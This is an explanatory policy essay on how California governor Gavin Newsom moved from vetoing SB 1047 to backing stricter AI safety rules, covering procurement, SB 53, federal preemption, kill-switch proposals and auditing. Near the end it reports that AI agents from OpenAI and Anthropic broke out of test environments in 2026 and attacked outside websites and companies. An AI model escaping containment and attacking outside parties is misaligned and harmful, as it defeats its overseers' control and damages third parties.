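Semafor wrote in July 2026 that politicians are trying to rein in technology companies while relying more and more on their products. Newsom also has to avoid alienating companies and donors as he prepares for a presidential run. A state that depends on Claude to answer calls or patch its software would be harmed if Anthropic withdrew the product or raised its price. Officials could therefore hesitate to regulate the company strictly, even if nobody asks them for leniency. This is an argument about incentives and does not show that any purchase has changed a decision. Using several suppliers, as Poppy does, reduces the state's dependence on any one company but not on the industry.

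In the March order, Newsom called procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". On this view, the state has more control over companies when it is their customer. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy agreed, telling Axios that companies would have to show "baseline responsible AI practices" to reach the world's fourth-largest economy. Other policy sources thought the order might lack strong legal force but would still influence companies that wanted the state's business, according to Axios' *California becomes the testing ground for AI rules* (2026).

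The order's text gives this answer only limited support. It gave officials 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. Companies would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order does not set a minimum standard or require anyone to check what companies say about their own policies. *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order "legally modest in its ambition".

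Another clause asks for recommendations on how to keep the state from hiring companies that have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Such a restriction could have a real effect, but only after a court had ruled against the company.

The Next Web called the Anthropic agreement the first major deal from the order's framework. But Newsom announced the deal a month before the recommendations were due, so it is weak evidence that the state made new standards a condition of buying.

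The existing rules mostly apply to agencies. Before using a generative AI tool with state data, an agency must complete a risk assessment and send it to the Department of Technology. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) extends this requirement to tools that agencies had already bought. Both Caltrans tools went through the process, and Poppy was rated moderate risk. Agencies also remain responsible for accuracy and privacy under the Anthropic agreement, according to StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price*. The assessment checks how the state uses AI and doesn't set a general safety standard for the models, though an agency that turns down a risky product puts some pressure on its maker.

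The state's known spending on AI is also small for this industry. The three pilot contracts came to $3.9 million, part of which went to consulting firms, while OpenAI alone has raised more than $180 billion. The Anthropic agreement could become much larger if many departments and cities sign up, but the procurement rules would still apply only to sales to government. A company could ignore them and keep selling to everyone else in California, which it could not do with a state law on AI safety.

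## How did the leadership argument shape his decisions on AI safety law?

Newsom invoked California's lead in AI when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and when he signed SB 53 in 2025. In 2026 he sought stronger powers than those in the bill he had vetoed. The leadership argument helps explain why he wanted light rules at first, but not why he changed his mind.

### The veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. Developers of the largest models would have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. They would also have needed the ability to turn off any model they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Most startups would have been exempt. Wiener pointed out that the rules covered only companies that spent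 over $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one (adapting an existing model), according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

Most of Newsom's objections in the veto message are technical. The bill regulated models based on their cost and the amount of computation behind them, which he thought were poor guides to danger. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large system's "most basic functions" without considering whether people used the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

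The economic reason takes up much less of the message. Newsom warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and, near the end, of "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". He did not predict that companies would leave California or estimate what the bill would cost them. He had also warned of a chilling effect at the Dreamforce technology conference that month. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, was blunter, arguing that the bill would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

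These reasons support different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a better bill would cover more companies, including startups, and would probably cost the industry more, but if the main worry is innovation, it would require less of them. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener mocked the message's claim that SB 1047 "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

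Newsom could answer that a law based on how people use AI would avoid both problems, because it could be strict about AI in power grids and relaxed about other uses. But some of the worst risks, such as help with making a bioweapon, come from a model's general abilities, and a developer can't tell in advance which users will exploit those abilities.

Wiener's more serious complaint was that the veto left companies with only voluntary commitments, which "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the veto message line by line in his newsletter, thezvi, wrote that the bill would mostly have required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

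Newsom denied opposing regulation. He wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarking, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). None of them required frontier developers to have a safety plan.

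He also asked three experts to help design better rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fortune reported that Li was a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her AI startup had raised $230 million. Critics could reasonably have expected the group to favor the industry.

### The signing of SB 53

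The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The report started from Newsom's premise, calling California "the epicenter of global AI innovation" and saying this gave the state a "unique opportunity" to support frontier AI while addressing its risks. But it also recommended more transparency from companies, on the principle of "trust but verify", and Wiener used the report in writing SB 53.

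Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply.

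SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in a few places. For example, it covers companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, and it lets the public report incidents too. But it has no shutdown requirement, no outside audits and no Board of Frontier Models, the state body that SB 1047 would have created.

SB 53 also relies on size. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's main technical objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to the law he signed. He might reply that a crude threshold does less damage when companies only have to publish and report. That would be a sensible answer, but it would mean the burden on companies mattered more to him than the threshold.

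In the signing announcement from the California Governor's Office, Newsom said that California had shown it could protect communities while its AI industry "continues to thrive", and that SB 53 "strikes that balance". The announcement also repeated the veto message's count of 32 top companies.

### The case against federal preemption

In 2025 Newsom also had to defend California's right to pass such laws. When the expert report came out in June, Congress was considering a spending package from President Trump that included a moratorium on state AI regulation, as Government Technology reported. The report argued that well-crafted state policies could protect consumers and still leave room for federal action. In July, the Senate voted to remove the moratorium.

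Newsom's staff used California's rank in AI to help defend the state's AI laws. In announcing the expert report, the California Governor's Office cited the state's share of the top 50 AI companies and the size of its economy as reasons to expect California to play "a pivotal role" in the future of AI. The staff used the top-50 figure again that September in replying to the Republican hearing in Congress. The argument is that California has many AI laws and still has most of the top companies, so its laws can't be doing much harm and Congress should leave them alone.

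This is reasonable evidence about the laws already in force, but not about SB 53, which had not yet taken effect when Newsom said that California had "proven" its approach. The companies might also have stayed for the talent and investors despite the rules.

Supporters of federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, can also use the same premise against Newsom. If most of the leading developers are in California, its legislature is in effect writing rules for the whole country, although only Californians elect it. Companies also face proposals from many other states, with more than 600 AI bills in 47 states by September 2026, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026).

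Newsom says he would welcome a federal law if it were strong enough. In November 2026 he asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress has moved some way toward his position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December members had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.

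### The 2026 order and recommendations

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16. He wanted outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and wider reporting of incidents in which companies lose control of a model. He also asked how the state could require a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order did not require companies to build one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

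The order also sped up two laws that Newsom had signed the week before. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

The state released the recommendations on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they drew on advice from four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. The table compares the recommendations with the two bills.

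| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Companies write a plan and give it to the attorney general | Companies write, publish and follow a framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Companies must be able to turn off models they control | None required | Companies must show they can, and the state can order it in an emergency |
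| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Within 48 hours for critical incidents |
| AI that designs its successors | No limit | No limit | The state could impose a cap |

On each of these points, the recommendations are at least as demanding of companies as SB 1047 was. The cap is a power the state would hold in reserve to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page that calls for an immediate cap, quotes the recommendations: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners argue that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

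Auditor independence is another open problem. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, but lawmakers would still have to decide who selects and pays the auditors.

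The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes enthusiastic safety advocates. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI wrote that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the recommendations became law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had expected the kill switch proposal to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised. Newsom's staff chose these comments, so they are not a fair sample of opinion, but some advocates praised specific proposals. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, for example, welcomed mandatory evaluators inside companies.

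Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who had helped lead the 2025 expert group, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. That is not an endorsement of the cap or the state's shutdown power. Kuang reported that Trump, who wants faster development because of competition from China, had already dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

Nick Maduros, by then head of the Government Operations Agency, responded to the worry about competition by calling safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin". This may be true of some rules, since people are more likely to use AI they trust. But a cap on automated research would slow some work by design, and Newsom had treated the two goals as in tension when he vetoed SB 1047.

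In his statement on the recommendations, Newsom wrote that the state was showing the country "what responsible leadership looks like" while Trump left AI companies to regulate themselves. He did not mention the companies in California. Leadership now meant being first to regulate, and his main reason for acting was federal failure. He overstated that failure. Hashim and colleagues reported that by early December the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

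### Becerra and the special session

Newsom had not called a special legislative session by December 1, but he said that day that he would prefer one because new laws could then take effect immediately (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). However, the new Legislature was not due to be sworn in until December 7, so the decision would more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Newsom planned another executive order for the following week to let agencies prepare for laws the Legislature had not yet passed.

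He said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, but did not name them. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

Becerra was slower to commit. In September neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would endorse two of Newsom's requirements, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning the election, he called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to work quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His list did not include a cap on recursive self-improvement.

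### Why did Newsom change his position?

Newsom used the leadership argument to justify both a veto and a signature, so it cannot by itself explain the change. A governor who believed the argument would neither leave the industry unregulated nor sign a law that he expected to drive it away. But many different laws fall between those extremes, so the argument is of limited use in predicting which ones he would sign.

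The companies' positions predict his decisions better than the leadership argument does, at least until November 2026. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405. Curi described California as largely aligned with the AI companies it regulates and noted that the companies were already working toward shutdown tools.

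This does not show that the companies decided the outcome. OpenAI changed its position on the California bills only days before the September order, as public alarm grew, and it may have been reacting to the same events as Newsom. The November recommendations also go well beyond the two bills the companies endorsed.

Kuang attributed Newsom's change to the public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in 2026 and attacked outside websites and companies. The incidents were also new evidence, and Newsom had written in 2024 that rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". If he meant that, the incidents should have made him reconsider. The alarm and the evidence came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one moved him, but either would explain why he acted in September 2026 and not a year earlier.

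The lack of federal law is a weaker explanation because Congress had not acted in 2024 either. Newsom's confidence in Washington did change. In the veto message, he pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing, but by 2026 he was accusing the federal government of "reckless failure".

His presidential prospects probably affected the timing and presentation of his decisions. Curi reported that other possible Democratic candidates, including former vice president Kamala Harris and Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker, were taking up AI safety in the same week as his order. Newsom then released the November recommendations in Washington. Politico described him as presenting them as a national model before a likely run, according to Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026). But ambition could just as easily have led him to protect his relations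 with the industry, and critics of the 2024 veto might suspect that it had. Tougher rules served his ambition only once voters were worried about AI.

Newsom also had less to lose by late 2026. When he vetoed SB 1047, he had more than two years left as governor, so he would have had to deal with any damage the bill did to the industry. The November recommendations still had to pass the Legislature, and Becerra would have to enforce them.
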